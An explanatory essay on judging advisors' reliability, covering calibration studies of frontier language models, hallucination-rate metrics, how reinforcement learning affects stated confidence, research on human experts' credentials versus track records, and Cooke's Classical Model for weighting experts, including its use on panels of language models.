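OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a leading model, was far too confident in a test on research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked it to list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 62%, but it settled nine of them, or 10%. Its expected calibration error was 0.51. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time, and giving 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

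The probabilities still contained information. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. In a randomly chosen pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the ratings are useful for choosing which problems to try but poor as probabilities. The test is harsher than most because the model had to forecast its success before it began, rather than judge an answer it had already produced. It also chose the problems by its own ratings, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

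*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a smaller gap in a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions with known answers. The model's stated confidence was about 98%, and it was right about 82% of the time. An overseer could correct for that by reading 98% as 82%. But the model put almost all its answers in the 90–100% range, so its corrected confidence would be roughly calibrated but do little to separate good answers from bad, like that of the advisor that always says 45%. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the scale. It was close to calibrated in the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across models from six developers, 120 of the 167 wrong answers in the buried version had a stated confidence above 80%.

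Models differ widely in calibration, and the differences do not simply follow accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 slightly older models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, although it also rewards resolution. Their breakdown by type of question is more informative. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about physical puzzles and the exact words of well-known books, but slightly underconfident on questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular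 kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

A model can be wrong most of the time and still state its confidence fairly accurately. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 or 0.13 for three models on proof tasks, while the stated confidence of the others was usually off by 70 to 90 points. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 41% of the time, but its calibration error was 0.05 at its highest level of confidence.

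An overseer who distrusts a model's stated confidence might instead ask it the same question many times and check how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on graduate-level science questions with GPT-4.1, now an old model. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

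Some of this overconfidence probably comes from training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were rewarded. For reasoning tasks, developers often give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of how confident the model was. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, unless something in the training works against it, the best strategy under this reward is to put all of the model's probability on a single correct response. They argue that this certainty carries over to similar questions, including ones the model gets wrong.

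Training Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, in this way raised its average confidence from 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model became more accurate.

Adding a penalty for bad calibration to the same reward, as earlier researchers had done, improved calibration but made the model less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Ma and colleagues trace this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, the adjustment that raises accuracy fastest also tends to worsen calibration. They therefore reward the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, and judge the confidence partly by how many of several attempts at the same question succeed. On mathematics tests, this cut the model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and kept accuracy about as high as with ordinary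 reinforcement learning.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports an even larger improvement from training a model to state its confidence. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy stayed near 35%. The model must also have learned to give its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones, at least on average, because its Brier score was 0.166. A model with the same 35.8% accuracy that said 36% every time would also have a low ECE, but by Murphy's formula its Brier score would be 0.358 × 0.642, or 0.230.

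*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model whose confidence starts out bunched around a few values explores too little during reinforcement learning. Training it beforehand to use more of the confidence scale improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones on 16 benchmarks. Reinforcement learning can damage or improve calibration, depending on what it rewards. Outsiders rarely know which rewards a developer used, although *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* suggests that the three best-calibrated models it tested almost certainly had extra training that tied confidence to correctness.

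### Guessing is not the same as being wrong

Saying "I don't know" is a crude statement of confidence, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models fail to say it. Its test of factual knowledge, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

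wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This fraction measures how often a model answers wrongly among the questions it did not get right, so a model that knows nearly everything can have a high rate with few mistakes in total.

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 11%. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and the rate is the share of the other 42% that it got wrong, so about 5% of all its responses were wrong. Readers can work out the figures for some other models from Artificial Analysis' net score, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

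| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Argon is wrong least often but gives no correct answer to about half of the questions. The best advisor of the three depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

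*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. It also ranked Astra second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. If Astra's accuracy lies between Carbon's 58% and Fable's 79%, then between 12% and 25% of its responses were wrong, far below 59%. These rates can change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that stated 98% confidence and was right 82% of the time, had a rate of 92% on the earlier version of the test. The rate fell to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

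### Deciding which answers to accept

Suppose that rechecking an answer costs the hospital $10 of a pharmacist's time, and that acting on a wrong one costs $200 on average. If an answer has probability p of being right, accepting it unchecked costs 200(1 − p) on average. That is less than $10 when p is above 95%, so the hospital should accept answers above 95% and recheck the others. (Whether busy pharmacists would stick to such a rule is another matter.)

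Two calibrated advisors can each be right 80% of the time and still lead to different costs. If one assigns 80% confidence to every answer, the rule sends all of its answers to be rechecked, which costs $2,000 for 200 answers. Suppose the other assigns 98% to half of its answers and 62% to the rest. The hospital accepts 100 answers, expects two of them to be wrong at a total cost of $400, and spends $1,000 on rechecking the other 100, for a total of $1,400. Artificial Analysis uses similar reasoning in its Decision Score. The score takes the payoff from accepting answers above a threshold and sending the rest elsewhere, and averages it over every possible threshold.

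A ranking alone would show the hospital which answers to recheck first, but the probabilities must be right for it to know when it can stop. If an advisor gave every answer a 98% probability of being correct and only 82% were, all 200 answers would pass the 95% rule. The hospital would recheck nothing, act on about 36 wrong answers and lose $7,200, even though this advisor is slightly more accurate than the other two.

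## Credentials and past scores in studies of human experts

The hospital has so far treated its senior pharmacists' verdicts as correct, partly because they are senior. Researchers have tested how well observable traits such as seniority predict people's accuracy. They ask people with different credentials the same questions and check whether those with better credentials come closer to the correct answers.

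### What experts think of each other

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, studied 123 life scientists at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, on fields such as public health, quarantine and weed ecology. Each workshop had 13 to 25 participants, from near-novices to people with decades of experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on questions about the workshop's topic. They then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the organisers had taken from sources such as unpublished experiments. Finally, they saw each other's estimates, discussed them in most cases, and answered again in private.

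The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Across all the workshops, the correlation between people's self-ratings and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Agreement was high even where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for only about a minute. People with more years of experience also tended to get higher ratings, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

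They had much less to do with accuracy. Correlations between how well regarded people were and how well they did ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that each group had at least one member who was consistently fairly accurate, but that only a test could identify that person.

This is good evidence against the strong link that the participants expected, but weaker evidence that there is no link. In a group of 20, a correlation must be at least about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and five to ten questions are too few to measure anyone's accuracy well. In most of the groups, the better-regarded members did somewhat better. The average correlation across the six groups, weighted by size, is just under 0.2 in both rounds.

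The average of a group's answers after discussion was usually about as good as its best-regarded member's answer, or better. So the hospital would probably get more reliable judgments from several pharmacists who discuss a case and then answer separately than from the most senior one alone.

### Rank, citations and field

Professional rank was no better at predicting accuracy in a larger study. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied how the workers were motivated. Some earned a few cents for every 100 points, while others earned money for a charity. Then 208 economists and psychologists, given the average scores under three of the treatments, forecast the averages under 15 others. The actual averages for those 15 were between 1,200 and 2,300 points, and an individual academic's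 forecasts were off by 169 points on average.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the academics. Academics with more citations were less accurate, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once DellaVigna and Pope controlled for rank and field. Having published on the topic of a particular treatment did not improve accuracy either, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 8 points. Famous professors don't appear to have answered the survey any faster or less carefully than the others, so rushing probably doesn't explain their results.

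The academics wrongly predicted both that the 15 most-cited participants would be more accurate than average and that the doctoral students would be less accurate.

Academics as a group predicted the size of the results more accurately than outsiders, but they were no better at ranking the treatments from least to most effective. Online workers who made the same forecasts missed by 272 points on average, about 100 more than the academics. But when DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the online workers' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the academics. The online workers had a fair idea of what motivates people but guessed too low for everyone.

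*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a wider range of studies than the single key-pressing experiment. It examines the first 100 projects on a website where researchers collect predictions of their results before publishing them. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to compare with the forecasts. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the field of the study did not improve accuracy. A paid panel of repeat forecasters was more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters in general were not.

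There is similar evidence from medicine. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews a study that asked physicians to predict whether treatments in clinical trials would work. Those who had worked on a trial were slightly less accurate about it than independent observers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The same study found no correlation between accuracy and the h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers a researcher has written. Another study in the life sciences found a positive correlation of 0.15 between h-index and accuracy.

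### What one scored answer can reveal

DellaVigna and Pope had more success with a very short track record. One of the 15 treatments paid workers 4 cents per 100 points. It was a convenient test item because the forecasters already knew the results for 1 cent and 10 cents, so they could work out a good answer with a little thought.

People who did well on the 4-cent test item also tended to forecast the other treatments well. For each 100 points closer to the truth that an academic came on the test item, their forecasts for the other treatments were 9.5 points closer on average. The gain was 23.8 points for students and 31.4 for online workers. Other treatments worked about as well when used as the test item, so the 4-cent question probably measured a general ability to forecast, or willingness to try, and not just skill at forecasting the effects of piece rates.

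DellaVigna and Pope explain the difference between the groups with a simple model in which part of each person's error is random noise and some people are noisier than others. If everyone were equally noisy, a good answer to one question would be luck and wouldn't help predict the next. The more people differ in noisiness, the more strongly a good answer suggests that the person is less noisy than most. One answer therefore revealed little about the academics, who were fairly alike, but more about the online workers, who ranged from careless to excellent.

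DellaVigna and Pope then tried to pick the best forecasters in advance. They predicted each person's accuracy from the test item, the time spent on the survey and the person's stated confidence, using a formula fitted to other people's results. The average forecast of the top fifth of students by predicted accuracy missed by 73 points, as did that of the top fifth of online workers. The average forecast of all the academics missed by 95. Selecting among the academics in the same way brought no clear improvement.

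In the larger set of 100 projects, DellaVigna and Vivalt report a substantial correlation between people's accuracy in one study and in another. In the key-pressing study, students and online workers who expected to do well had smaller errors, but across the 100 projects, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Vivalt (2025) attributes this negative relationship to overconfident forecasters, whom the researchers could follow from one study to the next.

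### Comparing the predictors

A fair comparison of traits and records requires the same people, the same questions and the same measure of accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein made such a comparison with 515 people from the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that produced the first superforecasters. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and tested how well various facts about the person predicted accuracy on one half. They calculated any measure that depended on the person's forecasts from the other half.

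The table shows some of their results. A positive correlation means that forecasters with higher values of the trait tended to be more accurate. The last column shows the chance, calculated from the correlation, that the forecaster with the higher value is the more accurate of two chosen at random. This figure is approximate because the calculation assumes that the trait and accuracy both follow a bell curve.

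| What is known about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 | 70% |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | 65% |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 | 60% |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 | 59% |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 | 53% |
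| Questionnaire on open-mindedness | 0.10 | 53% |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 50% |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 | 50% |
| Questionnaire on conscientiousness | −0.13 | 46% |

Past accuracy is a much better predictor of accuracy than the other measures. Intelligence is the best predictor among the traits that an assessor could measure before the tournament began, and two short, free tests of numeracy and reasoning predicted accuracy as well as a longer set that included commercial tests. Having an advanced degree did not predict accuracy. Self-rated expertise did not predict it either, even though people who called themselves experts on one half of the questions nearly always did so on the other half.

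After past accuracy, the best predictors of a person's future accuracy are their forecasting habits, such as how much they change their estimates in response to news. Someone who moves from 60% to 65% when a minor story breaks is probably weighing the evidence, while someone who jumps from 20% to 90% and back is probably reacting to headlines. An assessor can observe these habits during a forecasting tournament, but a CV doesn't show them.

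Atanasov and Himmelstein put all the predictors into one statistical model that drops any predictor that adds too little predictive power. It kept past accuracy and several measures of forecasting behaviour, and dropped intelligence, political knowledge, education and self-rated expertise. More intelligent people do tend to forecast more accurately, but their test scores added too little once the model included past accuracy and forecasting behaviour.

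The 0.74 correlation probably overstates how useful a track record is to most overseers. (An earlier analysis of the same data gave 0.75.) The two halves of each person's record came from the same period, so someone who was attentive that year would do well on both. An overseer usually scores an advisor now and relies on it later. Between successive seasons of the tournament, people's accuracy rankings correlated at only 0.37 for one pair of seasons and 0.44 for the other. On the table's scale, that means picking the better of two forecasters about 62% to 65% of the time. In the project's prediction markets, where people traded on outcomes and the organisers ranked them by earnings, the correlations were lower, at 0.25 and 0.18.

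### Why figures from different studies don't line up

Atanasov and Himmelstein also collected 89 correlations from 16 earlier publications. The ones for credentials include 0.03 and 0.13 for education and zero and 0.15 for the h-index. The season-to-season figures are several times higher, so a record is probably a better guide than a degree, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of how much better.

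One reason is that the studies scored accuracy on different numbers of questions. A score based on few questions contains a lot of luck, and luck weakens its correlation with everything else. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the correlation between scores on two equally long sets of questions. In the Good Judgment data, halves of about 21 questions had a reliability of 0.74. By the standard formula for shortening a test, five such questions would have a reliability of about 0.40. If a trait had a true correlation of 0.30 with skill, it would show one of about 0.26 in the longer test but only 0.19 in the shorter. Some of the weakness of status in Burgman and colleagues' workshops could come from this alone.

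The studies also differ in whom they let in. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140. Intelligence would hardly predict accuracy there, because everyone would have plenty of it. Similarly, comparing full and assistant professors reveals little about whether professors know more than people in general. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts' estimates within their own field were generally better than those of laypeople. (AI systems differ from each other far more than professors do, so weak correlations among professors needn't carry over to them.)

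Studies also measure accuracy differently. Some used Brier scores, others ranks, and others calibration alone. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, for example, found a correlation of 0.33 between fame and overconfidence. That is a reason to discount a famous pundit's certainty, but it doesn't show that famous experts have worse Brier scores.

Past accuracy also has an advantage in all these comparisons because it is usually measured the same way as the outcome it predicts. A scoring method that favours cautious people, for example, will favour them both times. An overseer who cares about something slightly different, such as dangerous errors alone, should expect past accuracy to correlate less strongly with it.

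### Before the first scores arrive

Forecasting researchers call the lack of any record at the outset the *cold start* problem. A later tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, shows how long it lasts. One competing team, which included Atanasov and Himmelstein, tested its forecasters' reasoning and political knowledge before they began. A 2021 analysis of the team's data tracked how much the tests and the growing record each contributed.

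In the first season, in 2018, 326 active volunteers forecast political and economic events. The information available before any results came in (the tests, age, gender and education) explained a modest 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. In the second season, with 547 paid online workers and fewer tests, it explained 11%.

By the time 20 questions had been settled, the forecasters' past performance predicted their later accuracy better than the tests and personal details did. After 80 questions in the first season, the two kinds of evidence together explained 57% of the differences in their accuracy, using a score that adjusted for the difficulty of each question and how early people answered. With a simpler score that adjusted only for difficulty, the figure was 34%.

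Performance in this analysis included how many forecasts people made as well as how accurate they were. The volunteers chose which questions to answer, and on average each answered only 14 of the 188, so after 20 settled questions most had very few scored answers. Until about 40 questions had been settled, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made was a better guide than their accuracy. Many of the extra forecasts were revisions, and people who revise often tend to be more accurate. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts a session, so they differed less in how many they made. Among them, past accuracy was the best guide from the start.

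Education was the most useful early predictor for the volunteers in the first season but useless for the paid workers in the second. Only 11% of the paid workers had a bachelor's degree, so there was little variation in education among them.

Lawrence Brown's *How Important Is Past Analyst Forecast Accuracy?* (2001) compared two ways of predicting which stock analysts would forecast company earnings accurately. One used only an analyst's past accuracy, and the other used several characteristics, such as experience and the number of companies the analyst followed. The two performed about equally well. An investor who knows an analyst's record can therefore skip the characteristics, but one who doesn't can still learn something from them. Earnings come out every quarter, though, so an experienced analyst has had many chances to learn from mistakes.

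### Experience with and without feedback

Experience may be a useful trait to judge experts by only if they often see the results of their decisions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had documented the errors of confident experts, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters who seemed to judge dangerous situations correctly within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had the chance to learn its patterns through practice and feedback.

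The first condition is a regular environment, in which the signs an expert can observe reliably predict what happens next. If share prices move unpredictably over the next month, thirty years of watching them will not teach anyone to predict them. The second is an adequate chance to learn those regularities, which takes long practice and prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment does not help someone who never finds out which of their judgments were wrong. Kahneman and Klein add that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition that experience has never tested.

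Weather forecasters meet both conditions reasonably well. Burgman and colleagues point out that these forecasters' predictions carry their names and can be checked within days. Forecasters of social experiments seem to meet only the first condition. Their field has some regularity, since the average forecast in the key-pressing study had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. But academics rarely write down what they expect an experiment to show, so they seldom learn how far off they were. This may be why full professors forecast no better than doctoral students. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that regular forecasting with feedback would make academics more accurate and correct their beliefs about who forecasts well.

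An overseer can judge an expert better by checking the two conditions than by counting years of experience. At the hospital, a pharmacist who approves too high a dose of a sedative will probably hear about it within hours, when the patient can't be woken. If she approves a drug that slowly damages the kidneys, the harm may appear months later at another clinic, and nobody may trace it back to her. Her twenty years of experience are therefore good evidence that she judges sedative doses well, but much weaker evidence that she judges the risk of kidney damage well. The hospital could make her verdicts on slow-acting harms more trustworthy by following up a sample of those patients and telling her what happened.

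## Weighting advisors by questions with known answers

The hospital may ask several advisors the same question and get different answers. It could follow the advisor with the best record, or give everyone an equal say. The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology, is a compromise between the two. An assessor tests each advisor on *seed questions*, whose answers the assessor knows or will soon know. The assessor then gives the advisors who do well more weight on questions that nobody can answer yet. Analysts have used the method to estimate volcanic hazards and how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels.

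### From seed questions to weights

Suppose the hospital is considering a new blood thinner and wants to know how many of its patients would suffer serious bleeding each year. Two advisors, D and E, each give three values. Each thinks the true number has a 5% chance of being below their lowest value, a 50% chance of being below their middle one and a 95% chance of being below their highest. D says 20, 40 and 60. E says 60, 70 and 80.

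D and E also give three values for each of ten seed questions, such as what percentage of last year's patients stopped taking a certain antibiotic early. The hospital can work out the answers from its records, which neither has seen.

Each advisor then gets a score for *statistical accuracy*. The three values create four intervals, to which the advisor has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. D's true answers fell in these intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which is about right. E's fell there 2, 3, 3 and 2 times, so four of the ten lay outside a range that should miss only one in ten. The mismatch is

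T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the probability of an interval and s is the share of true answers that fell in it. T is 0.89 for D and 6.22 for E. The score is the p-value of T, the probability that an advisor whose intervals were exactly right would show at least this much mismatch by luck. A chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom gives 0.83 for D, the highest possible score on ten questions, and 0.10 for E.

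The other score, *information*, is higher when the advisor's values are closer together. For each question, the analyst finds the range that covers every advisor's values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. If r is an interval's share of that range, the information is Σ p ln(p/r). On the antibiotic question, D said 10%, 20% and 30%, E said 50%, 55% and 60%, and the truth was 25%. The extended range runs from 5% to 65%, and the information is 0.75 for D and 1.36 for E. E was wrong but more precise, so E scores higher. Suppose each advisor's average over all ten questions equals its score on this one.

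| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Information | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |

An advisor whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff gets zero weight. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes several ways to set the cutoff. The analyst can try every cutoff, score the resulting average on the seed questions as if it were another advisor, and keep the cutoff whose average scores best. This typically gives weight to only one or two advisors. A fixed cutoff of 0.05 would keep both D and E.

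The last step is to average the advisors' distributions. D gives a 5% chance of more than 60 cases of bleeding and E gives 95%, so the weighted answer is 0.82 × 5% + 0.18 × 95%, or about 21%. Equal weights would give 50%.

Averaging the three values themselves is easier but makes the panel overconfident. With equal weights, it gives 40, 55 and 70, which leaves only a 5% chance of fewer than 40 cases, although D puts that chance at 50%. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that panels combined this way failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 real studies.

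If one more true answer had fallen below E's range instead of inside it, E's accuracy score would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.014, and its weight from 18% to 3%. Cooke wants accuracy to dominate so that experts can't make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow, but this also lets a single answer change the weights a lot. He accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, and argues that the differences usually are large. In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

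Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, rejects the Brier score for this purpose. He imagines two forecasters who each give the same spread of rain probabilities, from 5% to 95%, over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it always rains after a forecast above 50% and never rains after one below 50%. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, which Cooke takes to show that the score favors the wrong forecaster. But the second has excellent resolution, so an overseer who corrected its probabilities, as the hospital could correct C's, would be right every day. The Classical Model weights advisors without correcting their answers, so it cannot benefit from that resolution.

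### Whether the weights help on new questions

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In 32 of them, the performance-weighted average scored higher than the equal-weighted one on the product of accuracy and information. But they scored both averages on the same seed questions used to set the performance weights, which gave the performance-weighted average an obvious advantage.

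In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, tried a fairer test. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that luck alone would produce about one time in five. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they later tested 40. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they conclude that the method's score drops considerably on questions that were not used to set the weights, and they doubt whether seed questions are worth their cost. They also found that both performance-weighted and equal-weighted averages beat relying on the best expert alone.

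Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it favours whoever did badly on the missing question. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Weights based on how well each expert's probability fits the tosses are equal, so the average forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The new average gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the tail that was removed. Removing a head produces the same error in reverse. The objection is sound and is most serious when there are few seed questions.

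Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half, and used each half to set weights for the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. The probability of 20 or more wins by luck is small, at 0.0047. Cooke gives it as 0.0012, which is the probability of 21 or more.

Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits. Averaged over the splits, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be less than one in a thousand.

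The weighted average's advantage shrank on new questions, as Lin and Cheng had found. Its combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weight average's on the original questions, but only 1.4 times on new ones. Its statistical accuracy on new questions was lower, at about three quarters of the equal-weight figure. Its combined score was still higher because its information score was about twice as high, which corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% values.

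Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, an independent team, found a similar pattern in forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, they divided 58 experts into eight groups and asked them 13 questions about future surveys of the reef. For the typical group, most kinds of performance weighting gave a statistical accuracy of 0.36, the same as equal weighting. The better versions raised the group's information score from 1.14 to about 1.6. The comparison used the same questions to set and test the weights, so it probably overstates their benefit.

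Whether narrower ranges are worth some loss of accuracy depends on the decision. A hospital that has to order a drug in advance may prefer a narrow range, since planning for anything from 20 to 80 cases is expensive. If it is deciding whether the drug is safe enough to use, it may prefer a wider range, which is less likely to exclude a disaster. Colson and Cooke regard the loss of accuracy as small compared with the enormous differences between individual experts. But a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test, which is too few to give much evidence that an advisor's ranges are too narrow.

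Performance weights can help only if some experts really are better than others. Cooke tested this in 58 studies by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. The real panels looked different in most studies, though Cooke estimates that luck could explain the differences between experts in a fifth to a quarter of the studies. The method also needs at least one good expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, its advantage on new questions depended more on the best expert's accuracy than on the number of experts or seed questions.

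### Choosing the seed questions

All these tests use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions. They don't show that skill carries over to the questions of interest, whose answers usually stay unknown for years. Weighting advisors this way assumes that it does, and the main support for that assumption is the choice of seed questions.

Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that require the same knowledge as the questions of interest and share their format. The questions should be neither easy to guess nor too hard for an expert to make a reasonable judgment, and at least two people who know the field should review them. Predictions are better than questions about the past. For the blood thinner, the hospital might ask how many patients on its current drug will need treatment for bleeding next month. Questions about the drug's chemistry would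 be less useful, because a good chemist may have little idea how often elderly patients take the wrong dose.

Seed questions that closely resemble the questions of interest also tend to resemble each other. If all ten concern bleeding on the same wards in the same month, one unusual event, such as a flu outbreak, could push every answer above what a sensible advisor expected. The p-value treats the ten surprises as independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts who faced related seed questions. The usual score failed up to 68% of them at a cutoff that should have failed 5%. By Calleo's baseline estimates, the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

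The hospital can reduce this problem by drawing its seed questions from different wards and seasons. Checking whether the advisors agree can't replace these questions. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found that, in data where the true answers were known, agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed.

### Language models as the experts

Zheng and Zhang (2026) adapted the method to panels of language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*. They took multiple-choice questions from two public tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds. They scored each model with the logarithmic score and made its weight proportional to e raised to that score. This penalizes low scores much less than Cooke's rule does. On MMLU-Pro, for example, GPT-5.4 scored −1.15 and Claude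 Sonnet 4.6 scored −0.61, so GPT-5.4 would get a little over half of Claude's weight.

On a panel of seven models of mixed quality, this weighting answered 87.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. Claude alone got 88.0%, so an overseer who used the seed questions just to pick the best model would have done as well. But the weighted panel gave a wrong answer with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude. Equal weights reduced these confident mistakes just as much, so the reduction came from averaging.

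The weights mattered more when some advisors were bad at one subject. Zheng and Zhang took a panel of three real models and added five artificial advisors that were confidently wrong about economics but reliable elsewhere. With equal weights, the panel got 67% of the economics questions right. One overall weight per advisor raised this to 85%, and separate weights for each subject raised it to 89%. Separate weights need enough seed questions, though. On the panel of seven, they did slightly worse than overall weights when there were five seed questions per subject, and slightly better when there were fifty.

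Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models to repeat an ice-sheet study that had used Cooke's method. Five simulated experts, all running on the same model, gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates, which Lorenz and Fritz pooled with equal weights. The middle estimate of sea-level rise for 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the true value.

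Lorenz and Fritz tested the approach on questions with known answers by having simulated panels predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity tests. The two models' average errors were only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, but the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the truth in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in other models, whose ranges were meant to contain the truth 99% of the time but did so about 65% of the time.

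Seed questions would expose such ranges before anyone relied on them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists simulated experts as one way to estimate the risks of AI, but calls their calibration against ground truth a key unresolved challenge. It adds that forecasting benchmarks do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for those risks.

### When an advisor can answer thousands

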